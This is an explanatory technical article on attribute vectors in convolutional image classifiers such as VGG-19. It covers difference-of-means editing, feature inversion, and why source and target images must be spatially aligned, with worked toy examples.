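# Semantic directions in image classifiers and their need for aligned training images

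## What is a semantic direction in a classifier, and what does "aligned" mean?

A semantic direction is a vector inside an image classifier along which one property that people recognise, such as age or facial hair, changes while the rest of the picture stays roughly the same. The usual example uses a network trained to sort photographs into the thousand object categories of ImageNet, a public collection of labelled images. "Bearded" is not one of the categories. A researcher runs face photographs of men without beards (the source set) and men with beards (the target set) through the network and records the numbers that its inner layers produce. Subtracting the source set's average from the target set's average gives a vector for "bearded". The researcher then adds this vector to the numbers for a new clean-shaven face and searches for an image that would produce the sum. The result is the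 same man with a beard.

*Deep Feature Interpolation for Image Content Changes* (Upchurch, Gardner and colleagues, 2016) described this method. A year earlier, *Deep Manifold Traversal* (Gardner, Upchurch and colleagues, 2015) described a more complicated way to make similar edits. The list of differences is called an attribute vector, and it is an estimate of the semantic direction. The network's weights stay fixed, and the two piles of face photographs are used only to compute the vector. Both papers warn that these photographs have to be aligned, which can mean three different things. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of what the numbers in the vector are.

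### What the numbers are

Both methods used VGG-19, a convolutional network that Simonyan and Zisserman trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs (*Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, 2014). The network receives a photograph as a grid of pixels, each with a red, green and blue value. The first layer slides a filter, three pixels by three, across the grid. At every position, it multiplies the pixel values under the filter by the filter's weights, adds up the products and replaces any negative total with zero. Each filter produces a grid of responses, called a channel, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs, such as an edge at a certain slant, and low values elsewhere. The first layer has 64 filters and so produces 64 channels. Stacked together, they form a feature map, which holds a list of channel values at each position. The next layer runs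 its own filters over that feature map, and so on through sixteen convolutional layers. The deepest layers have 512 channels and respond to larger and more complicated patterns.

VGG shrinks the grid by pooling at five points. It divides each channel into two-by-two windows and keeps only the largest value in each. A window holding 0, 5, 1 and 0 outputs 5. Moving the 5 to another corner of the window doesn't change the output, since any reshuffling inside a window leaves the maximum the same, as Fleuret notes in *Pooling*. If the 5 moves across the window's edge, it appears in the neighbouring output position instead. Pooling therefore gives some tolerance to small shifts, but only locally and approximately, as Kainz cautions in *Deep Learning*. After two rounds of pooling, one step on the grid spans 4 pixels of the photograph; after four, it spans 16. A chin that sits 40 pixels lower in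 one picture than in another is therefore still two or three positions away in the coarsest map that either early method used.

Arithmetic on whole images requires turning these grids into a single vector, usually by flattening them, which means writing out every value in a fixed order. Gardner and colleagues used three layers from the middle and later parts of VGG-19. For a photograph of 250 by 250 pixels, the layers give 256 channels on a 63 by 63 grid, 512 channels on a 32 by 32 grid, and 512 channels on a 16 by 16 grid. Flattened and joined end to end, these form a vector of 1,671,424 numbers. The space of all such vectors is the feature space, and each photograph is one point in it.

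Flattening keeps every value but drops the layout. In their Stanford lectures, Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism of networks that stretch an image into one vector at the start, because this loses the spatial structure. Each coordinate in the flattened list stands for one channel at one fixed place in the frame, and nothing marks two coordinates as neighbours. If a hundred such lists are averaged, each coordinate of the average mixes whatever the photographs showed at that place.

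### Why the classes come apart

The last layer of VGG turns a vector h of 4,096 numbers into a thousand scores, one for each category. The score for category k is w_k · h + b_k, a weighted sum plus a constant, and the category with the highest score is the predicted category. "Tabby cat" scores higher than "fire engine" exactly when (w_cat − w_engine) · h + (b_cat − b_engine) is above zero. The points where the two scores tie form a hyperplane, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. Two groups of points are linearly separable when some hyperplane has all of one group on one side and all of the other group on the other. Since the last layer can draw only flat boundaries, once adjusting it no longer helps, any further gain in accuracy has to come from the earlier layers moving cats and fire engines to opposite sides of a hyperplane.

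Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, describe this as pressure from the training objective on the last layer, with separability in earlier layers arising only as a by-product. They measured that separability with linear probes, which are simple linear classifiers trained on a layer's activations while the network itself stays unchanged. In ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, a probe on the raw pixels misclassified 99% of validation images. The error was 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last, with an almost unbroken decline in between. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) reports experiments in which, with long enough training, the last-layer features of each class shrank onto the class average. A layer in that state would have discarded most of what distinguishes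 one cat from another, which is one reason to look for beards in earlier layers.

The training objective doesn't require a flat boundary between bearded and shaven faces. Upchurch and colleagues rely on earlier findings that a network trained on sufficiently varied objects also supports linear classifiers for categories outside its training. They argue from this that moving along a single vector should take a face across the boundary. The inference is reasonable but not guaranteed, because a plane can separate two groups even if the faces don't all cross it by the same displacement. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) also points out this gap.

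### Difference of means and cosine

Write φ(x) for the flattened features of an image x. The attribute vector is a difference of means:

w = (average of φ over the target set) − (average of φ over the source set)

The edit replaces φ(x) with φ(x) + αw, where the number α sets how strong the change should be.

Suppose the feature space had only two coordinates, one that rises with facial hair and one that rises with age. Real coordinates rarely match single traits this neatly. Images of three shaven men have features (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 3), which average (2, 3). Images of three bearded men have features (4, 3), (5, 5) and (6, 4), which average (5, 4). The attribute vector is the difference between the averages, (5, 4) − (2, 3) = (3, 1). Adding α times this vector to the features of a new shaven man at (1, 3) gives (4, 4) when α = 1 and (2.5, 3.5) when α = 0.5.

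He has also aged by one unit, because the bearded men in this small sample were on average a little older. If the first shaven man grew a beard and nothing else about him changed, he would go from (1, 2) to (4, 2), a difference of (3, 0). To say how close the estimate (3, 1) comes to that, researchers use the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point opposite ways. It does not depend on the vectors' lengths, so (3, 1) and (6, 2) have a cosine of 1. For (3, 1) and (3, 0), the cosine is 9 / (3.16 × 3), or about 0.95, which corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees.

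In a space of 1.67 million dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine within about a thousandth of zero. A cosine of 0.3, which would look like a poor match in two dimensions, can therefore be a strong sign of agreement. However, real features are far from random, so a fair baseline has to come from real images.

### Why not subtract pixels?

One can also do the same subtraction on the photographs themselves. Gardner and colleagues tried a version of this by blending a picture of Harrison Ford pixel by pixel towards the average "senior" face. The edit in feature space was clearly better and sharper than this pixel blend.

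A colour photograph of 250 by 250 pixels is a point in a space with 187,500 coordinates. Nearly every point in that space looks like static. Photographs of real things occupy a thin region, usually pictured as a curved surface, or manifold. Halfway along the straight line between two photographs of faces, each pixel is the average of two unrelated pixels, so the image looks like a double exposure. The line has left the surface, much as a straight tunnel between two distant cities runs underground. Upchurch and colleagues call the resulting artefacts ghosting.

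Bengio, Mesnil and colleagues (2013), in *Better Mixing via Deep Representations*, conjectured that deeper layers unfold this surface. (The literature also calls this flattening, which is unrelated to flattening a feature map into a list.) They reasoned from an ideal case in which a representation has separate coordinates for identity, pose and lighting. One could then change the lighting by a large amount and still have the features of a plausible photograph. The surface would be flat, and straight lines between points on it would stay on it. Under their conjecture, real networks only approach this ideal, and deeper layers come closer to it.

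The experiments behind it were small. Bengio and colleagues used two kinds of network that learn without labels, deep belief networks and contractive auto-encoders, on handwritten digits and faces of 48 by 48 pixels. They interpolated between an image and its 200th nearest neighbour at different depths, then mapped the midpoint back to pixels. In one example, interpolating in pixel space produced two overlapping mouths, while interpolating at the second layer produced one. Depth made no visible difference when they interpolated between an image and its nearest neighbour. Both early editing papers cite this work as a hypothesis about convolutional networks, which is a fair extension but goes well beyond what the experiments tested.

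Later measurements on actual classifiers give the conjecture little support. Kaufman and Azencot (2023), in *Data Representations' Study of Latent Image Manifolds*, estimated the curvature of the image surface layer by layer in twelve trained VGG and ResNet models. It rose steeply at the start, stayed level through most of the network and jumped again at the output. In one ResNet it went from 0.00016 at the input to 3.0 at the end. They made these estimates from near-copies of each image with fine detail deleted, so the results describe the surface very close to each image and are weak evidence about the long stretch between one man's face and another's. Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations*, studied the longer paths that natural videos trace frame by frame. Standard image classifiers made those paths more crooked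 than they were in pixels. Only networks with adversarial training, which includes images altered on purpose to cause mistakes, tended to straighten them. By contrast, *Predicting and Enhancing the Fairness of DNNs* (2023) reports that training lowers the curvature of each class's region, though by less than a tenth on the small-image benchmark CIFAR-10.

Adding a beard requires only that one particular shift lead from the features of one plausible face to those of another. That could hold even if the space is badly curved in other respects.

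### Three meanings of "aligned"

Spatial alignment means that corresponding parts sit at the same image positions in every example. For faces, this involves rotating, scaling and cropping each photograph until the eyes and mouth fall on the same pixels. Gardner and colleagues mean spatial alignment when they write that "images must be well aligned", as do Upchurch and colleagues when they call alignment "a necessary requirement". Only the subject has to line up; the backgrounds in Gardner and colleagues' face photographs varied freely.

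The source and target sets should match as wholes, with the same mix of everything except the attribute, including the same proportions of old men, smiles and faces turned to the left. Upchurch and colleagues describe a target set full of older people and a source set full of younger ones, which would yield a vector that also ages the face. The same thing happened on a small scale in the two-coordinate example. Gardner and colleagues don't state this rule, but when they turned brown hair blond, some of the eyes turned blue.

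A counterfactual pair is two images that are identical except for the attribute. Photographs of a man before and after he grew a beard would qualify only if the light, pose, expression and clothing were also the same. Sonthalia and colleagues formally define a counterfactual pair as two samples that agree on every concept but one, and observe that such pairs of images are almost never available. Even a handwritten 2 and a handwritten 3 differ in style and stroke width, whereas in text one can make a pair by swapping a word.

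A set of images can meet one of these demands without meeting the other. Passport photographs are spatially aligned, but the bearded men among them may still be older than the rest. Snapshots of two well-matched groups may show heads in different parts of the frame. In a collection of counterfactual pairs, every bearded image has a shaven counterpart, so the two sets are always matched, and the difference of their means equals the average of the differences within pairs. But different pairs may not be spatially aligned with each other, so one man's chin may be where another man's forehead is.

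Upchurch and colleagues needed spatial alignment and matched sets, and they considered a counterfactual pair ideal but unobtainable. With a picture of the actor Robert Downey Jr. and the same picture with a beard, one subtraction would isolate exactly the change they wanted. Without the second picture, they estimated the difference from two sets of pictures of other people, one with beards and one without. Researchers who want true pairs now tend to make them. For example, *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) renders street scenes in a driving simulator and changes one thing at a time, because no suitable photographs existed.

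## How is a direction computed and turned back into an image?

Both early methods send a photograph through VGG-19, shift its features and then search for an image that has the shifted features. Deep Feature Interpolation shifts the features by adding a multiple of one attribute vector. Deep Manifold Traversal, which came a year earlier, finds a new shift for each photograph instead of using an attribute vector. It searches for a small shift that makes the features less like those of the source set and more like those of the target set.

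### Deep Manifold Traversal

Such a search needs a score for how much a point in feature space resembles one set rather than the other. Gardner and colleagues took theirs from the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. The test looks for the function whose average over one sample differs most from its average over the other. If even that function has almost the same average on both, the samples are probably alike. Among functions built from a measure of similarity k (a kernel), the winner has a simple formula. Statisticians call it the witness function:

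f(z) = (1/m) Σ k(s_i, z) − (1/n) Σ k(t_j, z)

Here z is any point in feature space, s_1 to s_m are the features of the source images, and t_1 to t_n are the features of the target images. Gardner and colleagues used the Gaussian kernel:

k(a, z) = exp(−‖a − z‖² / 2σ)

The similarity between a and z is 1 when they are equal and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The constant σ sets how fast it falls. The witness function is therefore the average similarity to the source images minus the average similarity to the target images.

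In the earlier two-coordinate example, the shaven men were at (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 3) and the bearded men at (4, 3), (5, 5) and (6, 4). With σ = 10, the new shaven man at (1, 3) has an average similarity of 0.892 to the shaven men and 0.426 to the bearded men, so f is 0.466. At (4, 4), the averages are 0.749 and 0.892, so f is −0.143. Lowering f moves him towards the bearded men.

Lowering f without restraint goes too far. Gardner and colleagues found that the search then ends at a typical member of the target set and keeps little of the original person. They therefore added a penalty on the size of the change. For a photograph with features z, they look for the shift u that minimises

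f(z + u) + λ‖u‖²

A large λ keeps changes small. The λ values used are tiny because f always lies between −1 and 1, while ‖u‖² sums squares over 1.67 million coordinates. Reducing λ from 6 × 10⁻⁸ to 4 × 10⁻⁸ made faces steadily older.

Gardner and colleagues also required u to be a weighted sum of the features of the example images and of the photograph itself. With 2,000 source faces, 2,000 target faces and one photograph to edit, the program has to find 4,001 weights instead of 1.67 million coordinates. Every distance in the kernel can be computed from dot products between pairs of images. The program computes a 4,001 by 4,001 table of these dot products once, and after that the time needed to evaluate f doesn't depend on the size of the pictures. They hoped that this restriction would also keep the result close to the features of real photographs. That relies on the conjecture of Bengio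 and colleagues about deep layers, because a weighted sum of real feature vectors doesn't necessarily correspond to any possible picture.

The faces came from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of 13,143 photographs with scores for 73 attributes. A classifier had predicted these scores, and some were wrong. To reduce the effect of these errors, Gardner and colleagues took the 2,000 faces with the highest "senior" scores as the target set and the 2,000 with the lowest as the source set. They then aged seven random faces and that of the actor Aaron Eckhart. The aged faces had wrinkles, greyer hair and bags under the eyes, while clothing, background and lighting hardly changed. The quality dropped with fewer example images. Running the whole algorithm on raw pixels gave clearly worse results.

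The method also worked on images other than faces. Using 2,051 daytime and 1,507 night-time pictures from one webcam, it shifted a city view towards night. Lights appeared in the windows, the buildings turned from grey to blue, and the water reflected the lamps, but the sky stayed as blue as it had been during the day. Gardner and colleagues suggested that a network trained to recognise birds and aeroplanes treats the sky as background and does not represent it in its deeper layers. They didn't test this explanation, but in both methods a shift in feature space can change only what the features record.

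The main obstacle was memory. The features of 4,001 faces came to about 6.7 billion numbers and filled 25 GB, and each edit took 18 minutes. For the webcam pictures, at 900 by 600 pixels, the features filled 186 GB. Finding the shift took 132 minutes, and reconstructing the image took another 43.

### From the witness function to one vector

The program has to keep every example's features because the influence of each example depends on how far it is from the point that is moving. Calculus gives the direction in which f falls fastest at z:

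(1/σ) [ (1/n) Σ k(t_j, z)(t_j − z) − (1/m) Σ k(s_i, z)(s_i − z) ]

Each image contributes to the shift, which moves z towards the target images and away from the source images. The kernel gives nearby images more weight than distant ones. For the shaven man at (1, 3), the bearded man at (4, 3) has a weight of 0.64 and the one at (6, 4) only 0.27. Because the weights depend on z, different faces get different shifts, and the best direction can change as z moves.

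Suppose now that σ is very large compared with the squared distances between images. All the weights are then close to 1, the terms in z cancel, and the bracket becomes the target mean minus the source mean. That is the attribute vector w. The direction is the same at every point and for every face. With the penalty included, the best shift is

u = w / (2λσ)

This is the edit φ(x) + αw with α = 1/(2λσ). Deep Manifold Traversal therefore reduces to Deep Feature Interpolation when the kernel is extremely wide. With a narrower kernel, the two methods can produce quite different shifts.

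The simpler version doesn't give extra weight to similar faces, though Upchurch and colleagues recovered some of that effect by averaging only the 100 examples nearest to the photograph. But the simpler version needs far less memory, because a program can compute a mean by keeping a running total and discarding each image's features after adding them. For a photograph of 250 by 250 pixels, the total takes about 7 MB, regardless of the number of faces.

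### Deep Feature Interpolation

Upchurch and colleagues presented the method in 2017 at CVPR, a computer vision conference. It computes the features φ of every image, takes the difference of means, w, and forms φ(x) + αw for the photograph x. Finally, it searches for an image z whose features φ(z) are as close as possible to that sum.

The subtraction works because VGG replaces negative values with zero, so no feature is negative, and most are zero for any one image. If a feature responds only to the striped collar of one man among the hundred in the target set, averaging shrinks its value to a hundredth. Features that respond to a detail of a single source image shrink in the same way, so the subtraction leaves almost nothing of either. A feature that responds to a moustache has a high value in nearly all the target images and almost none of the source images, so its value stays high after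 the subtraction.

The number α controls the strength of the edit. Upchurch and colleagues set it with the rule

α = β / ((1/d) Σ w_i²)

where d is the number of coordinates and β is a constant chosen by hand. For (3, 1), the attribute vector in the small example, the mean of the squares is (9 + 1) / 2 = 5. With β = 0.4, the value they used for most of their face edits, α is 0.08.

Under this rule, the step has length βd / ‖w‖, so a longer attribute vector leads to a shorter step. The dot product of the step with w is always βd. If images are scored by w · φ(x), as in a simple linear classifier, every edit therefore raises the score by β per coordinate. Upchurch and colleagues chose the rule because they found that one value of β then worked somewhat more consistently across attributes. They still had to adjust β between tasks, using 0.15 for mild ageing of very large photographs and 2.8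 for filling in missing parts of shoes.

The shoe task used the same arithmetic. To fill a hole in a picture, Upchurch and colleagues used complete pictures as the target set and copies with the same region blanked out as the source set. These are counterfactual pairs, since each copy differs from its original only in the missing region. When the centre of a face was missing, the filled-in part matched the skin tone, wrinkles and pose of the rest. But the method failed to draw glasses even when the stems were still visible at the sides of the head, probably because w contains the average of a hundred faces, most of them without glasses. When half the picture was missing, an existing generative model did better.

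### Turning features back into pixels

No formula can convert VGG features back into an image, because the network discards some of the information. For example, it turns both −3 and −7 into zero, and pooling keeps only the largest of four numbers. Both early methods instead used feature inversion, which Mahendran and Vedaldi described in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2014). A program starts with random noise, runs it through the network and measures how far its features are from the desired ones. It then uses backpropagation, which normally shows how to adjust a network's weights, to find how a small change in each pixel would affect that distance. The program adjusts the pixels to reduce the distance, leaves the weights unchanged and repeats the process several hundred times.

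Upchurch and colleagues looked for the image z that minimises

½‖φ(x) + αw − φ(z)‖² + μR(z)

The first term measures the mismatch in features. The second, total variation, measures how much neighbouring pixels differ:

R(z) = Σ [ (z_{i,j+1} − z_{i,j})² + (z_{i+1,j} − z_{i,j})² ]

Here z_{i,j} is the pixel in row i and column j. The weight μ was 0.001 in both early methods.

The smoothing term is needed because an image can have the right features and still look like nonsense. Mahendran and Vedaldi tried to recover 100 photographs from the layers of AlexNet, an older ImageNet classifier. They measured the mismatch between the recovered image's features and the original's as a percentage of the typical distance between the features of two different photographs. For the last layer, weak smoothing left a mismatch of only 5.3%, but the images barely resembled anything natural. With smoothing a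 hundred times stronger, the mismatch rose to 8.5%, and recognisable pieces of the original appeared. Adversarial images are also possible because features only loosely constrain how an image looks.

Mahendran and Vedaldi found that penalizing the plain differences between neighboring pixels left isolated spikes in the image, at the points that pooling had sampled. Squaring the differences removed the spikes but also blurred real edges, because it penalizes a sharp change more than a gradual one. For example, the plain differences add up to 9 both for a row of pixels with values 0, 0, 9, 9 and for a row with values 0, 3, 6, 9, but the squared differences add up to 81 for the first row and 27 for the second.

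Both editing methods searched with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm. Unlike plain gradient descent, which uses only the current slope, L-BFGS also compares the last few slopes to estimate how the slope is changing, which lets it take better steps. A full record of these changes in slope for a 200 by 200 pixel colour image would need 14.4 billion entries, so the algorithm stores only a handful of recent steps.

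The search almost never reaches a perfect match. A feature vector has about nine times as many numbers as the photograph it comes from, so the features of all possible images fill only a thin part of feature space, and φ(x) + αw usually lies outside it. The sum may even contain negative numbers, which VGG replaces with zero in its own output. Inversion finds an image whose features are close to the sum, which corrects some of the errors in w. A convincing beard in the final picture is therefore good evidence that w points in roughly the right direction, but it doesn't show that φ(x) + αw was exactly the feature vector of a bearded man.

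Inversion is also the slow part. Upchurch and colleagues needed 20 seconds for an image of 200 by 200 pixels, and five minutes and 4 GB of graphics memory for one of 1280 by 960. A trained generative model typically took less than a second, but many such models at the time produced only images of 64 by 64 pixels. Convolutional filters can slide over a grid of any size, so Deep Feature Interpolation could edit large photographs without retraining. Upchurch and colleagues showed this by ageing three faces and adding facial hair to them at about a megapixel, using examples from a collection of 100,000 high-resolution photographs.

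### Why three layers?

The convolutional layers of VGG-19 form five blocks, separated by pooling. Both methods used conv3_1, conv4_1 and conv5_1, the first layers of the last three blocks. For a 250 by 250 pixel photograph, these layers supply 61%, 31% and 8% of the coordinates.

Upchurch and colleagues wanted features that allow straight-line edits and also determine the picture in detail. They preferred deep layers for the edits, in line with the conjecture of Bengio and colleagues, but needed earlier layers for the detail. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015) had already reconstructed images from single layers of VGG-19 in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*. Their reconstructions from conv1_1, conv2_1 and conv3_1 were almost perfect, while those from conv4_1 and conv5_1 kept the objects and their arrangement but lost the exact pixels. Conv3_1 was therefore the deepest of the five layers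 they tried that still determined the picture almost completely.

If the search matched only conv5_1, it could return a bearded man whose skin and shirt had also changed. An edit that used only layers from the first two blocks would be close to pixel arithmetic, with similar ghosting. The program instead searches for one image that matches three layers. The deeper layers influence what the image shows, and conv3_1 keeps the details in place.

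Both methods leave out the fully connected layers at the end of the network, which seems wise given Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions of photographs from AlexNet's layers. Reconstructions from every convolutional layer were faithful, though increasingly fuzzy with depth, while those from the fully connected layers showed only a composition of similar parts. When they reconstructed a picture of a flamingo from the deepest fully connected layer, the result showed several flamingos, or pieces of them, in different places and sizes. An editing method that used only the fully connected layers could hardly preserve a person's face.

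Upchurch and colleagues describe their choice of layers as an effective compromise. The reconstructions show directly how much detail each layer keeps, which is strong evidence for including an early layer. The argument for the deep layers is weaker because it rests on a conjecture that later measurements of curvature have done little to support.

### The comparison with an autoencoder

Upchurch and colleagues compared their edits with those of a generative model by Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues (2015), described in *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric*. In this autoencoder, one network compresses a face into a short code and another redraws the face from the code. During training, a third network learned to tell real faces from generated ones, which pushed the other two towards realistic pictures. Larsen and colleagues trained the model on celebrity photographs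 without using the attribute labels. Afterwards, they used the labels to compute the mean codes of faces with and without glasses, and subtracted one mean from the other. Both methods therefore used a difference of means, but they computed it in different spaces and got back to an image in different ways.

The test photographs came from Labeled Faces in the Wild and showed 38 men. Each method added six attributes to every face. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw the two results in random order, without knowing which method had produced which. They chose the one that best showed the attribute while preserving the man's identity. After a short tutorial, 136 workers took part, and each image received an average of 29.6 judgments. The workers preferred Deep Feature Interpolation by about 12 to 1.

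| Attribute added | Votes for Deep Feature Interpolation per vote for the autoencoder | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 4.57 | 82% |
| Mouth slightly open | 7.09 | 88% |
| Eyes open | 17.6 | 95% |
| Smile | 20.6 | 95% |
| Moustache | 24.5 | 96% |
| Glasses | 38.3 | 97% |

The question put to the workers favoured Deep Feature Interpolation. An autoencoder has to redraw the entire face from a short code, so the person may look different even before any edit. Deep Feature Interpolation starts from features that almost determine the original photograph. When it gave the racing driver Ralf Schumacher a moustache, his hairstyle, the wrinkle on his forehead, his sideways glance and his collar stayed the same. Upchurch and colleagues noted that the autoencoder often produced the right attribute but preserved identity less well. The votes therefore compare two complete systems and don't show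 that a classifier's feature space contains better directions than an autoencoder's.

The study was also narrow. It used one dataset and only men, because the dataset contains far fewer women. None of the men had beards, hats or glasses, and all had their mouths closed. Thirty opinions per image make the result for each image more reliable, but there were only 38 faces. The workers had to choose one of the two pictures, so a high ratio doesn't mean that the preferred picture looked good. The method was compared only with a 2015 model, which Larsen and colleagues had demonstrated on faces of 64 by 64 pixels. The result was surprising at the time, but it doesn't show how the method would compare with current editors.

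### What replaced the methods and what survives

Generative models have since taken over photo editing. *Instruction-based Image Editing* (Zang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces the change. The early systems were generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network classifies as real. They mostly made coarse changes within narrow domains. Diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise step by step, gave finer control and could follow text. Next came autoregressive models, which generate an image piece by piece, and hybrids of diffusion and autoregressive models. Users now type the edits they want. In November 2025, for example, Google announced that people could ask its Photos app to remove a friend's sunglasses, open someone's eyes or add a smile. These requests are close to three of the six attributes in the 2016 study. To make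 the edits accurate, the app uses other photographs of the same people from the user's library, whereas Upchurch and colleagues had no such pictures and had to use sets of photographs of strangers.

The mismatch term in feature inversion still helps to train these models. Zang and colleagues list the perceptual loss as a common training objective, and it has the same form as that term apart from a factor of one half. It compares the VGG features of the model's output with those of the desired image.

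The difference of means is also used in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, mostly on language models. Researchers run two sets of texts through a model, one with a certain property and one without, and subtract the second set's mean activations from the first's. They then add a multiple of the difference to the model's activations while it writes, which they call activation steering. This requires no inversion, because the remaining layers turn the altered activations into text as usual. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) calls the difference of means a widely used estimate of such directions and gives the edit as x + αd, the same formula as in 2016. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) compares several methods, including one that uses a single pair of prompts, and adopts the difference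 of means as simple and well supported.

*The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) also separates two kinds of comparison between the two sets, those between opposites, such as positive and negative sentiment, and those between presence and absence. Upchurch and colleagues used both kinds without distinguishing them. Their source set for glasses contained faces without eyewear, but their source set for smiles contained frowning faces. The smile vector therefore includes the removal of a frown, which a neutral face doesn't have.

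Researchers still use the method on images too. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) studies networks that process an image as a set of patches. To find a direction for a written word, the experimenters placed the word on 96 background pictures, paired each picture with a copy whose lettering was scrambled, and averaged the differences in features within each pair. The direction for an object category was the mean features for that category minus the mean features for all 1,000 categories.

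The weakness that Upchurch and colleagues warned about has also persisted. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) calls the difference of means simple and effective but reports that a single such vector usually mixes several concepts, just as the beard vector in the small example also made the man older.

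## Why must the images line up position by position?

Facial hair had one coordinate in the two-coordinate example, but in a flattened feature map it has one for every place in the frame where it could appear. Suppose a channel in conv5_1 responds to moustaches. For a photograph of 250 by 250 pixels, that channel is a 16 by 16 grid, which gives 256 coordinates. "Moustache at position 5" and "moustache at position 6" are separate coordinates, as unrelated in a dot product as moustaches and collars. Averaging the feature maps of many men produces a clear moustache only if most of the moustaches fall on the same coordinates.

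### One moustache, sixteen positions

Suppose a classifier has a single moustache channel on a grid of 16 positions, with a value of 1 where the moustache is and 0 everywhere else. The men in the source set are clean-shaven, so all their values are 0. If every man in the target set has his moustache at position 5, the attribute vector is 1 at position 5 and 0 elsewhere. A new man whose face is in the same place would change by that same vector if he grew a moustache, so the cosine between the attribute vector and his true change is 1.

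Now let the moustaches fall evenly over all 16 positions. The attribute vector is 1/16 everywhere, and its length is √(16 × (1/16)²) = 1/4. The true change for any one man is still a single 1 at a single position. The dot product of the two vectors is 1/16, so the cosine is (1/16) / (1/4) = 0.25. For P positions the same steps give

cos = (1/P) / (1/√P) = 1/√P

With four positions the cosine is 0.5, and with all 256 positions of the conv5_1 grid it is 0.06.

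No value of α fixes this. At α = 1, the edit adds a sixteenth of a moustache at every position. This is the closest any multiple comes to the true change, and it still leaves 15/16 of the squared error. At α = 16, the edit adds a full moustache at the right position and also at the fifteen wrong ones. More photographs don't help either, since they only make the spread more even.

The smeared vector detects moustaches perfectly. Its dot product with the features is 1/16 for every man with a moustache, wherever the moustache is, and 0 for every man without one. A vector can therefore separate two groups of images without error and still be useless for drawing the difference between them.

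Real collections are rarely scattered so evenly. Suppose that half the moustaches are at position 5 and the rest are spread over the other fifteen positions. The cosine is then 0.97 for a man whose moustache belongs at position 5 and 0.06 for anyone else. Some misalignment among the examples does little harm, but the photograph to be edited has to line up with most of them. When Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018) used one average direction for all faces in *Facelet-Bank for Fast Portrait Manipulation*, the beard could land in the wrong place if the pose was far from the average. Vectors from trained probes can depend on position too, as Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) found in *Explaining Explainability*.

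### What has to cancel

The attribute vector should also contain nothing except the attribute. Suppose the toy network has a second channel, for eyes. If the eyes are at position 2 in every photograph of both sets, both means are 1 there, and subtracting them gives 0. If the eyes are at position 2 in the source set but position 3 in the target set, the attribute vector has −1 at position 2 and +1 at position 3. Adding it would move the eyes as well as create a moustache.

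The eyes could also be scattered in the same way in both sets. Each mean is then about 1/16 at every position, and the difference between the means is close to zero. With 100 photographs in each set, chance variation typically gives this difference a length of √(2 × (15/16) / 100), or about 0.14. An aligned moustache contributes a vector of length 1, about seven times as long. A scattered moustache contributes a vector of length only 0.25, which is less than the roughly 0.27 that chance variation in four unrelated scattered parts would typically contribute together.

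Upchurch and colleagues write that if moustaches appear in very different places from image to image, "no specific subset of convolutional features" corresponds to a moustache.

The two kinds of scatter differ in one important way. A larger sample shrinks the residue from unrelated parts: with 2,000 photographs in each set it falls from 0.14 to 0.03. No sample size gathers a scattered moustache back into one place. This probably explains why, for Gardner and colleagues, only the subject had to line up: the backgrounds varied in both sets, and none of them was supposed to appear in the attribute. (A background that differed systematically between the sets would not cancel, however large the sample.)

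### Ghosts

Gardner and colleagues ran into this problem with webcam pictures. They used 2,762 from January and February as the source set and 2,858 from June and July as the target set, then altered two other winter pictures to look more like summer. Leaves appeared on the trees, and in one picture the grass turned greener and the snow began to fade. But that picture also gained a second, ghostly trunk near a small tree on the right. The tree stood in a slightly different place in the two sets, probably because the camera had moved.

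The ghost was visible only at intermediate edit strengths, and the toy example shows how a stronger edit can remove it. If the trunk is at position 5 in winter and position 6 in summer, the attribute vector is (−1, +1) on those two coordinates. A winter picture starts at (1, 0). Half the edit gives (0.5, 0.5), which is two faint trunks side by side. The full edit gives (0, 1), a single trunk in its summer position. The same explanation plausibly applies to Deep Manifold Traversal, which doesn't use a plain difference of means but also pushes away from source features and towards target features.

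For comparison, Gardner and colleagues ran an image-morphing program on the same pictures. Someone had to mark matching points by hand, and the program used a single summer photograph as its target. It didn't duplicate the trunk, but it visibly warped the area around the tree and the bank of the lake, and it left the trunk of the foreground tree showing through dense foliage.

The shoes that Upchurch and colleagues filled in are a cleaner test because these image sets consisted of counterfactual pairs (each shoe with and without the missing region). The filled-in regions matched the colour and style of the shoe, but some shoes had ghostly double outlines, which they attribute to shapes that were not perfectly aligned across the collection. Each pair gives the exact change for its own shoe, but the method averages the changes of 100 shoes whose toes and heels end at different places. The images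 therefore need to be spatially aligned even when every pair is perfect.

Upchurch and colleagues report that their method can't rotate an object or change its shape, and they say only that such tasks require aligned data. The toy example suggests why. To turn a head so that the nose moves from position 5 to position 6, the vector needs −1 at 5 and +1 at 6. On a face whose nose is at position 4, that vector leaves the old nose in place and adds a new one two positions away. A rotation has to move each feature from its current position, but adding a fixed vector changes the same coordinates in the same way in every photograph. One could align all the faces beforehand, but putting every nose at position 5 in both sets would remove the difference that the vector was supposed to capture.

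### How far receptive fields and pooling help

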